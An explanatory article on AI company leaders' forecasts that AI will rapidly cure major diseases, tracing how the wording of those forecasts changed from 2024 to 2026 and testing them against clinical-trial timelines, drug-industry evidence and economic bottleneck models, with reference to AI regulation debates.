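# AI company leaders' forecasts of rapid cures as arguments about AI regulation

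## What have AI company leaders predicted about medicine?

Since 2024, the leaders of the largest artificial intelligence companies have forecast that AI will greatly speed up medical research, and some of them expect cures for most major diseases within about ten years. Their forecasts concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. The forecasts have since become part of the debate over how governments should regulate those companies. One argument is that if cures are that close, a rule that delays AI might also delay the cures, and people would die waiting. Other people cite the same forecasts to argue for developing AI more slowly or approving new drugs faster.

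The forecasts differ more than press coverage suggests. Shortening the design of a drug is a much smaller promise than ending disease, and a ten-year deadline is much tighter if it starts today than if it starts after some future invention. Several of the best-known forecasts hold only if a stated event happens first. People tend to drop this condition when they repeat the forecast, and sometimes the person who made the forecast does too.

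### The companies and the speakers

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He trained in the field he makes forecasts about, with a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and a postdoctoral post at Stanford, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). He was vice president of research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

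Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* reported that he then became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021. DeepMind's original business plan was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". Hassabis told a Stanford audience in 2026 that by the second step he specifically meant science and medicine (transcript in McDowell, 2026).

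OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, comes from start-ups and investing and has no research background in biology.

### How a drug reaches patients

Drug development starts with discovery. Researchers choose a target in the body, often a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule or antibody that acts on it. They test the most promising one, the drug candidate, in cells and then in animals, mainly to learn whether it is toxic and what dose might be safe in people.

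Human trials come next, normally in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and find a dose. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to a few hundred patients and look for early signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. This phase has to run long enough for a difference to show, which can take years for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's. The company then sends its results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The review usually takes six months to a year. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials are never approved.

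NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years and that, according to drugmakers, testing and review take up the great majority of that time. So at today's speeds, even if an AI system designed an excellent candidate tomorrow, patients would still wait most of a decade for it. An approved drug isn't necessarily a cure, either. Many approved cancer drugs extend life by only a few months.

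### Amodei's essay of October 2024

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the most detailed of the forecasts, which many later versions shorten. It describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI. The essay begins by defining the technology, which Amodei calls "powerful AI" because he dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI).

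Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, so it can order materials, direct experiments and instruct people. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

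The definition of powerful AI matters because Amodei's forecast starts from its arrival, which he calls "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but wrote that it could also take much longer. He then set the question aside and assumed it would come reasonably soon.

In his central forecast, he guesses that once the threshold is reached, powerful AI could make the major discoveries of biology at least ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". To work out what this faster research would mean for patients, he asks what human scientists would have achieved by 2100 without AI.

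The answers vary a good deal in strength:

- **Infectious disease.** Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections. Drug-resistant strains in hospitals might hold out, and worldwide eradication would depend on poverty and inequality as well as science.
- **Cancer.** Deaths and new cases could each fall by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers left over.
- **Genetic disease.** Embryo screening could prevent most of it, and a safer successor to today's gene editing might cure most of it in people already living.
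- **Alzheimer's.** Prevention, probably by fairly simple means once scientists understand the cause. Existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse", so people who already have the disease might gain much less.
- **Heart disease, diabetes, obesity and autoimmune disease.** Only "improved treatment", although Amodei thinks most of these are easier problems than cancer.
- **Mental illness.** Most of it "can probably be cured", with a warning that he is no expert in psychiatry.
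- **Lifespan.** A doubling, to about 150 years. He reasons from the trend here, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century.

According to a footnote to the last item, even if science doubled the human lifespan within the predicted period, people might not know it by then, because they would first have to live through the extra years.

Amodei describes the predictions as guesses, says the list rests on no rigorous method, and expects it to be wrong in its details. The predictions depend on powerful AI arriving and on people dealing with its risks. Less obviously, the window also depends on fast trials. Amodei assumes that trials of a drug that works really well would take about a year from start to finish, and he cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. On what he calls an aggressive timeline, the whole list would come true 7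 to 12 years after he wrote, between late 2031 and late 2036.

### The forecasts of 2025

Altman's best-known statement came on 21 January 2025 at the White House, where he joined President Trump to launch Stargate, a data-centre project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. He said that as the technology progressed, people would see diseases get cured "at an unprecedented rate", and he mentioned cancer and heart disease. He promised cures, not just faster research. But he gave no deadline, and his only condition was that AI keeps improving, so it is hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong.

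Two days later, Amodei spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos, on a panel that included the chief executive of the drugmaker Pfizer. He repeatedly qualified his forecasts, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025). He guessed that AI could bring 100 years of progress in fields like biology in five or ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right", but called this "not a very exact science". He said that doubling the human lifespan over a century of ordinary research "is not at all crazy", and that if AI speeds up the research, "we may be able to get" there in five to ten years. He also said that companies would still need to run clinical trials, though he expected some late-stage trial work to move into earlier trials and some early trial work to move into the laboratory.

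Amodei had just guessed that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and he then described the enabling technologies as perhaps two or three years away. If the five years in this version start at the earliest of those dates, they end in 2031.

Observer's headline gave the timeline for AI doubling lifespans as "in 5 Years", and its article gave 2030 as the earliest date, counting from the day of Dario Amodei's speech. Gizmodo's editors changed "may" to "will" in the headline *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*, although the line under it quoted his remark about inexact science. Both articles included his "if" further down. The World Economic Forum (2025) left out the "if" in a one-line summary on its website and also widened the claim from "areas like biology" to "human progress in science".

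Hassabis made his most famous forecast in April 2025, on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. He made two claims that are easy to confuse. In the first, he said that it takes on average ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might cut that "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks", as quoted in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence*. But ten years is roughly how long the entire path from laboratory to approval takes, and design is only the first part of it. A viewer who didn't know this could easily conclude that new medicines would reach pharmacies in weeks.

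The second claim was about disease as a whole. Hassabis first gave no deadline, saying, "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease", according to VentureBeat. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked whether he meant the end of disease, Hassabis replied that this was within reach, "Maybe within the next decade or so". The headline of Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) keeps "could" but omits "maybe" and "or so".

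Unlike Amodei, Hassabis did not say his decade would begin at a particular threshold, so it seems to run from the interview to about 2035. In the same interview he put AGI five to ten years away, between 2030 and 2035. If curing all disease depends on AGI, which he did not say outright, his two forecasts leave zero to five years for clinical trials.

In a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman argued for building data centres on a vast scale. "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," he wrote. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. His forecast now depends on the amount of hardware, and he again gives no date. It also covers only working out how to cure cancer, and any treatment would still have to go through trials.

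### The forecasts of 2026

Amodei still attached conditions to his forecasts in early 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, described his 2024 essay as "the dream of a civilization" in which "the risks had been addressed". In a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that AI "will help us cure cancer" and almost immediately turned to "immense and grave risks". He gave no deadline, and the word "help" makes the claim modest.

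Hassabis gave a longer timeline. In February he told Fortune (2026) that he expected a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years. Isomorphic Labs' cancer drugs were still at the preclinical stage, and the company hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year. In a video interview published in June, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026), Hassabis said that nobody should simply trust a model's answer about a drug and that "You would need to test it in clinical trials". Yet Nickson introduced him as someone who believes AI could help cure every disease on Earth within the next decade. Nickson then told viewers that if AI cuts the search to weeks and validation still takes ten years, the cure is still ten years away.

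Hassabis partly answered this by saying that the search is "the thing that takes all the time". The drugmakers whom NDTV cites say nearly the opposite. Better quotation won't settle this disagreement, and how much a faster search could achieve depends on who is right.

Amodei's wording shifted over the second half of the year. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing the equivalent of ten years of scientific progress every year, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reported in August. The compressed 21st century requires roughly that rate, though a smaller speed-up might already have begun. The same article warned that his prediction "Is Not a Cure Timeline". That was a fair reading of the 2024 essay's central forecast, although the essay also lists diseases that he hoped to see defeated in the same period.

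By September, Amodei had written something much closer to a cure timeline. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opened with his belief that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". His 2024 essay gave the same number of years but counted them from the arrival of powerful AI. The new sentence doesn't mention powerful AI, and "next" makes the years run from the date of publication. A charitable reader could say that Amodei now thought powerful AI was very close, since the new essay describes AI advancing "drastically faster" from that summer on and links to the older one. He also kept "could" and wrote of AI "carefully wielded". Still, anyone who reads the sentence on its own will take it as a forecast for the 5–10 years after publication.

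The essay mainly argued for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development. Amodei opened this argument for slower progress with the most compressed version of the forecast he had yet put in writing.

Amodei made the most strongly worded prediction on 10 November 2026, in a 42-minute video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* also quotes him saying elsewhere in the video that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". He applied that condition to the age of miracles and qualified the prediction about the four diseases only with "I think". Headline writers used the prediction about the diseases.

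The November version promises more than the 2024 list for every disease it names. It predicts that heart disease will disappear, where the earlier list predicted improved treatment. It also drops the caveats that some rare cancers might persist and that some patients' Alzheimer's might be beyond repair. Making a disease a relic takes much more than a cure, because prevention or treatment has to reach nearly everyone. Amodei had used a similar image in 2024, but only as a hope and after several pages on limits, when he wrote of today's children growing up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy or smallpox.

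Amodei has barely moved his deadline, though forecasters often push theirs back as the years pass. Less than a decade from November 2026 means before late 2036, which is also when his aggressive 2024 timeline ended. He has, however, dropped his explanation of what must happen first.

### The main kinds of AI rule

Whether any of these forecasts is an argument against a rule depends partly on what the rule would require companies to do. The biggest difference between the proposals is whether they can delay a model at all.

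Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report information about its models, such as how it tests them for dangerous abilities and what has gone wrong. A California law adopted in September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Under such a law, a company can release a model whenever it likes as long as it makes the required disclosures honestly. The direct delay is therefore small, though a company that has to describe its testing in public may decide to do more of it.

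Pre-release approval goes much further, requiring a government or an authorised tester to clear an AI model before the company releases it. In the United States, a drugmaker likewise cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. This kind of rule is the most obvious source of delay for models, and the length of the delay depends on how many tests the law requires and how quickly the testers work. If the rule covers only public release, and not a company's use of a model inside its own laboratories, a developer could in principle use an unreleased model for biology research while it waits for clearance.

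Amodei's September essay proposes something between the two. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. He cites bank supervision as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement and called on governments to require it of the other companies. He does not describe the evaluators as having a veto over releases.

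The last kind of proposal is federal preemption, in which the US Congress passes a law that overrides state law. AI companies have often argued that they cannot sensibly comply with dozens of different state regimes. Opponents answer that Congress might cancel the state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea has kept coming back. Preemption can loosen or tighten the rules, depending on what the federal law contains.

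## Why might AI compress a century of biology into a decade, and why might it not?

The weight these forecasts deserve in an argument about regulation depends on the reasoning behind them, and the three leaders have published very different amounts of it. Altman's best-known statements about cures contain almost no reasoning. Hassabis reasons mainly from one success, AlphaFold. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes a long argument that draws on his years in biology, and he often says when a step is a guess. Critics have since disputed most of its steps, although some of their objections concern problems he had already described.

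### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei rejects both the view that superhuman AI would transform the world almost at once and the view that progress depends so much on experiments and institutions that extra intelligence would add very little. To work out where biology lies between these extremes, he borrows the economists' idea of a marginal return, the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to think about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

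Amodei lists five things that might limit what intelligence can achieve, and he calls the list a guess. Intelligence can't speed up some processes, such as cell division, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. Scientists may also lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People add constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

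He thinks only the laws of physics are absolute limits. Given time, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. He therefore expects the other limits to slow AI heavily at first and then less and less. That is plausible, and almost everyone agrees that the bottlenecks exist. The main open question is whether they will ease quickly enough for a forecast of five to ten years to be right.

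Amodei thinks the main limits on progress in biology are data, speed and complexity, with the rules on trials coming in later. Animal experiments can take months, and human studies years or decades. Even the large protein datasets he collected as a researcher were noisy and didn't show which kinds of cell the proteins came from. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treated human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as more serious obstacles than he did. Amodei's answer, at least for medicine, is that drugs are slow to develop but people generally use them once they exist. He contrasts this with nuclear power, where he blames regulation and misplaced fear for much of the lost benefit.

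### A few great discoveries

Many biologists have doubted that AI can do much for their field because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of a different kind of AI. Powerful AI, he says, would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing new ways to measure things. That ability follows from his definition of powerful AI, so it is an assumption of the forecast rather than evidence for it.

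His central claim about biology itself is that a tiny number of major discoveries, which he estimates at perhaps one a year, together "arguably" drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack cancer and put them back. The examples are important, but he gives no count of discoveries and no method for dividing up the credit, so both numbers are an experienced biologist's impressions.

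Amodei next argues that talent limits how often such discoveries happen, so many AI systems with that talent should make them more frequent. He gives three reasons.

Dario Amodei argues that more intelligence would speed up biology partly because the same few people tend to make the major discoveries, sometimes repeatedly, which suggests skill. If success came from running enough experiments, he reasons, the pattern would look more like a random search. That seems partly right. But a scientist with one famous discovery also attracts more money, better students and better equipment, and so would probably have more later successes than an equally talented rival without them.

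He also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR. He writes that scientists had known since the 1980s that it was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The history supports his argument less than he suggests. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but nobody then knew what they did. Scientists at a food-ingredients company, working with yoghurt bacteria, first showed by experiment in 2007 that the sequences protect against viruses. The editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer scientist might have guessed the function sooner, and one researcher who did guess it had to wait more than a year for a journal to publish the idea. But much of the 25 years went on gathering sequences and doing experiments, and intelligence alone doesn't remove that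 kind of delay.

The mRNA story, which Amodei also mentions, is about a different failure, a lack of support. Katalin Karikó had the right idea in the 1990s, but her university demoted her. More brilliant researchers would help with that only if someone funded them, or if AI also improved the judgement of the people who award grants.

His remaining reason is that successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts without massive funding, so ingenuity must have mattered more than resources. This is the weakest of the three, because scrappy projects that fail produce no famous discovery, so nobody counts them.

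Amodei adds that many of the great discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue a lot of them at once. From all this and his general experience, he concludes that hundreds remain to be made and that more talent could increase the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

Even if the great discoveries start to arrive ten times as fast, a century of progress fits into a decade only if the rest of biology speeds up too. Suppose the great discoveries account for half of all progress and everything else continues at its old pace. Total progress is then 5.5 times as fast, and a century's worth takes about 18 years. Amodei thinks the rest will speed up because, in his view, everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" the great discoveries.

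Genome sequencing, one of Amodei's own examples, suggests that a tool can improve enormously for twenty years without clearly increasing the supply of medicines. *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), Niko McCarty's reply to Amodei from the science publisher Asimov Press, puts the price of sequencing a human genome at $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, a fall of more than 140,000-fold. But Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says that the decline has stopped but productivity has not obviously improved. Amodei could fairly answer that sequencing sped up one step, whereas powerful AI would speed up nearly all of them. He could add that drugs per dollar is a poor measure of biological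 knowledge. But patients need that knowledge to produce drugs.

### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei calls the tenfold speed-up "my guess". He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both are speed-ups of at least a hundredfold, but he believes there is a fixed delay. Some experiments have to happen in sequence, and each takes a certain time. If the longest unavoidable sequence takes five years, adding more AI scientists would let more sequences run side by side. A great deal might then be finished by the end of year five, but most of it would still be unfinished at the end of year one.

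Ray Chen of GenScript Biotech, which helps companies combine fast laboratory testing with AI, describes the same delay from experience in The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. He says programmers and biologists both design something, build it, learn from the result and start again, but programmers get feedback much faster. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from AI's success with software, where a program can often be run and checked within seconds.

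Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He thinks this will probably happen but will speed up science less than people imagine, because beyond some point more intelligence doesn't help until the next experiment is done. People who expect AI to go far beyond the best human scientists find this too cautious. Such an AI might predict the results of many experiments well enough to skip them, or use robots to build far more laboratories. Nobody knows how long the unavoidable sequences of experiments are, and Amodei doesn't estimate them, so his forecast could be wrong in either direction.

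### From protein shapes to drug design

Hassabis starts at a later stage, with the design of a particular drug. A chemist who knows the shape of a target protein has a better idea of what might fit it. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million of them, and more than 3 million researchers now use it, according to Fortune. The next steps are to predict how a proposed molecule will attach to its target and how it will behave in the rest of the body. If software could do both reliably, chemists could screen huge numbers of molecules by computer and make only the best ones. Hassabis believes this could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient". Greater efficiency could mean spending less money, making fewer molecules or taking less time, and only saving time would directly bring a cure forward.

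AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can solve a biological problem on which physical modelling had made slow progress for decades. Amodei cites it as a proof of principle, while noting that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. AlphaFold also had unusually good data to learn from. Laboratories had measured and shared about 170,000 protein structures over five decades, and anyone could check a prediction against a measured structure. There is no comparable collection of data on what different molecules do inside a living person.

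Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which uses AlphaFold, made a similar distinction in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in March. He said machines can predict some things pretty well, but that the need for further basic science is much larger than anything AI can now supply.

### What a faster search would save

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the stages after discovery. Suppose that a drug takes ten years from the first idea to approval and that discovery takes 40% of that time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, four years shrink to about five months, but the other six years remain:

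speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.4/10 + 0.6) ≈ 1.6

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part of the process that isn't sped up limits the overall speedup, here to a factor of 1.7 even if discovery takes no time. Making discovery a thousand times faster, which is one reading of Hassabis's figure, would therefore save less than five months beyond what a tenfold speedup would save.

| Case | Discovery | Everything after | Total | Speed-up | Complete attempts in ten years |
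|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 | 1 |
| The same, with the later stages halved | 0.4 years | 3 years | 3.4 years | 2.9 | 2 |
| The same, with later stages of one year | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 7.1 | 7 |

The last row uses Amodei's assumption of one-year trials, which accounts for most of the gain. AI that finds drugs ten times faster delivers them 1.6 times faster with slow trials and seven times faster with one-year trials.

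If anything, the 40% figure overstates how much AI could help. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, says the stage before human trials takes about four years on average, a third of the 12-year total, according to ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*. He says AI tools already cut up to two years from that stage at Novartis.

### Amodei's replies on clinical trials

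Amodei anticipated most of this, and his first reply is that projects can run in parallel. The calculation estimates how long one drug takes but doesn't account for how many can be developed at the same time. If AI produced a thousand good candidates at once, each might still take 6.4 years, but all thousand would finish together. A century of progress could therefore fit into a decade even if no single drug were developed ten times faster.

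Parallel work helps less when each attempt depends on lessons from an earlier one. Amodei expects drug developers to need "a few tries", and by the table's figures, a few tries fit within ten years only if trials are fast. Companies could instead test many candidates for the same disease at once. If each had a 10% chance of success and the chances were independent, 20 candidates would give an 88% chance of at least one success. But candidates often share an idea about the cause of the disease and fail together when the idea is wrong, as happened for years with Alzheimer's drugs aimed at the protein beta-amyloid. Every trial also needs patients. newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;* says in its account of a *Wall Street Journal* article that finding enough suitable people and following them through a study remains among the hardest parts of the process.

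His second reply is that much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, and the statistics of clinical trials support this. In a common trial design, the number of patients needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25. However, these numbers are only for testing whether the drug works. To be fairly confident that a serious side effect strikes fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers have to give the drug to about 3,000 people and see no case, however well it works. Even a large effect may take a long time to detect, since a trial can show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's only after untreated people have had time to develop the disease.

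In his third reply, Amodei points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which do show that regulators can move fast. He thinks that even nine months was too long and two might have been enough. But the vaccines are an unusual model for other medicines. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, yet its trial needed some 43,000 volunteers because most people in either group didn't catch the virus during the study. The trial finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast. Governments had also paid for manufacturing in advance, and regulators first gave emergency authorisation when volunteers had typically been followed for about two months.

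Imatinib, a cancer drug sold as Gleevec, is a better guide to an ordinary disease. It turned a form of leukaemia that used to kill most patients into one that most can live with. Human trials began in June 1998 and the FDA approved the drug in May 2001, so even a drug this effective took nearly three years, which puts it in the third row of the table. Trials could perhaps go faster now, but Amodei's one year would be a large improvement.

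He also hopes, more speculatively, that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people. Narasimhan agrees that this could bring a dramatic acceleration, but says regulators would first have to believe the predictions. He thinks companies will have to keep testing drugs in animals and then in people for the foreseeable future. According to ynet, he expects average development time to fall from 12 years to eight over the next decade, and hopes the share of drugs entering human trials that eventually succeed will rise from 8% to 12%. Each drug would then arrive 1.5 times faster, and the same number of candidates would yield 1.5 times as many drugs. That would be excellent news for patients, but far short of a century of progress in a decade. However, Narasimhan is extrapolating from tools much like those his company uses now, so someone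 who believes in powerful AI could accept his numbers as a forecast for a world where it doesn't arrive.

### How well can anyone predict biology?

The calculation so far has assumed that AI can make discovery ten times faster, which McCarty questions. He sets aside clinical trials, animal testing and human disease and looks only at laboratory work on cells. He thinks this work is currently too slow and too poorly measured for the forecast to come true.

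Biology is slow partly for mundane reasons. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which McCarty says basically every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Experiments also fail for reasons that nobody would think to tell a computer about. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse and whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. Rodriques concludes that a robot would have to be able to detect an unexpected oily film in a dish before it could replace the person at the bench.

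The other problem is how much biologists still don't know. If a scientist takes a gene from the small plant *Arabidopsis* and puts it into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody can predict whether the cell will make a working protein. Hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, have no known function. Mice are even harder to predict. When researchers deleted a gene called *Akt1*, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the other 60% seemed entirely normal. Most laboratory methods also show a cell at only one moment, but scientists need to know how it changes.

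Biologists hope to build a virtual cell, a simulation good enough to replace many experiments. McCarty would love to see one, but he points out that its builders first need far better measurements of real cells. For the same reason, he doubts that biology today has enough good data for a superintelligence to use its full abilities. Claus Wilke, a biologist whom Dattani and Trefethen quote in *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, says more bluntly, "We still can't predict much of anything in biology."

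Amodei's best answer is that McCarty has described the work Amodei expects AI to do. Better measuring tools are the sort of discovery on Amodei's list. McCarty partly agrees. He thinks people could remove these bottlenecks without AI but would probably do so faster with it. His examples also show that some delays are less fixed than they look. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, but a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia doubles in 9.4 minutes. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and $10 billion. A non-profit called E11 Bio is trying to develop technology that would do it for under $100 million.

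It may also be possible to find drugs without understanding the biology. Semafor described new drugs, close to market in July 2026, that came from brute-force analysis of enormous datasets instead of a theory about the disease. If that approach keeps working, Wilke's complaint loses some force, because a company needs only a pattern that leads to a good drug. But finding patterns takes more data than theory does, and people can collect that data only as fast as laboratory work allows. The tenfold guess depends heavily on how quickly AI could improve the tools for collecting data, which neither side has shown.

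### What drugmakers have found so far

Finding more candidates sooner is of limited use if most of them fail in patients. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs about drug discovery for *Science*, has made this objection for years, and it applies to Hassabis's claim about designing a drug in weeks. Drugs mostly fail in trials because researchers chose the wrong target or the drug proved toxic, and designing a molecule for the wrong target faster only makes it fail sooner. Hassabis's best reply is that AI might also help choose targets and predict toxicity. That would be far more valuable than fast design, but AlphaFold's success with protein shapes is little evidence that AI can do this.

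In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed several drug executives about the forecasts, and most were scornful or at least doubtful. They have interests of their own, since the AI companies hope to transform their industry. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, gave the most specific evidence. Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* reports that Vertex had about 50 AI companies go through its data on 10,000 drug compounds, and that none of them came up with a working drug. When a technology executive told Leiden that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years, he thought it was "complete BS". Johnson's *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs* quotes him as saying that AI "just doesn't work by itself".

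The fifty failures are hard to dismiss, especially as evidence against a claim that today's tools are nearly good enough, but they are a weaker test of Amodei's argument. He said in 2024 that he was not talking about AI as a tool for analysing existing data, which is roughly how Vertex used it. Leiden also does not say how many drugs human chemists would have found in the same 10,000 compounds, and the answer could well be none. Amodei does not claim that AI would work alone, either. ynet reports that at Anthropic's stock market debut he spoke of sufficiently powerful AI working with people. Leiden himself considers AI useful as a scientist's co-pilot.

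Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey gave the newspaper a more general reason for doubt. About a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of drug development come from off-target effects, which are unintended effects of the drug on the body. Current AI models struggle to predict them. An AI that predicted them all would save companies a great deal of money and spare many patients harm, but it would leave the other three quarters of the failures. Devereson also said that investment goes to the easiest problems rather than the most important ones, newmoney reports. Venture capital and private equity firms put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, about twice as much as two years earlier, and the FDA has not yet approved an AI-designed drug.

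The other executives offered judgements more than evidence. Pascal Soriot, who runs AstraZeneca, said that claiming AI will cure cancer is "maybe a little bit of a jump". George Yancopoulos, the chief scientist of Regeneron, doesn't believe that AI will miraculously cut the time needed from 15 years to five. Even that threefold gain is far below Amodei's tenfold, though Yancopoulos was talking about how long the work takes and Amodei about how much biology gets done. Both men have watched promising ideas fail for decades, and they are right that this is a reason for humility, but they can't infer much from it about what a system that doesn't exist yet would do. Their scepticism counts most against forecasts that leave out the condition of powerful AI, as Amodei's sentence of September 2026 did.

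### Growth economists and the weakest link

Economists have worked out a general version of the bottleneck argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential and the scarcest one holds back the rest. They call such tasks weak links. In a simplified form, with equally important tasks, output is

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

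where Yᵢ is the amount done of task i. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and when it is below 1, no amount of the other tasks can make up for a missing one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical reply to Jones, gives his value as 0.2, which makes the inner exponent −4. Suppose that machines then did 90% of the tasks infinitely well while people did the remaining 10% exactly as before. Total output would rise by a factor of only 1.8. At 99% it would rise by 3.2.

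Those figures apply only if everyone stays in their old job. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining tasks. If they all did so in the simplified example, output at 90% automation would rise about 18-fold. But many of the slowest steps in medicine are waits, which extra workers can't shorten. Adding a thousand chemists to an Alzheimer's trial, for example, would not make the patients' memories decline any faster. So the gain in drug development could be closer to the pessimistic figure than the gain in most of the economy.

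Jones and Tonetti include research in the model, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth still speeds up slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until about 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. These numbers are tentative because the paper is a preliminary draft and the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

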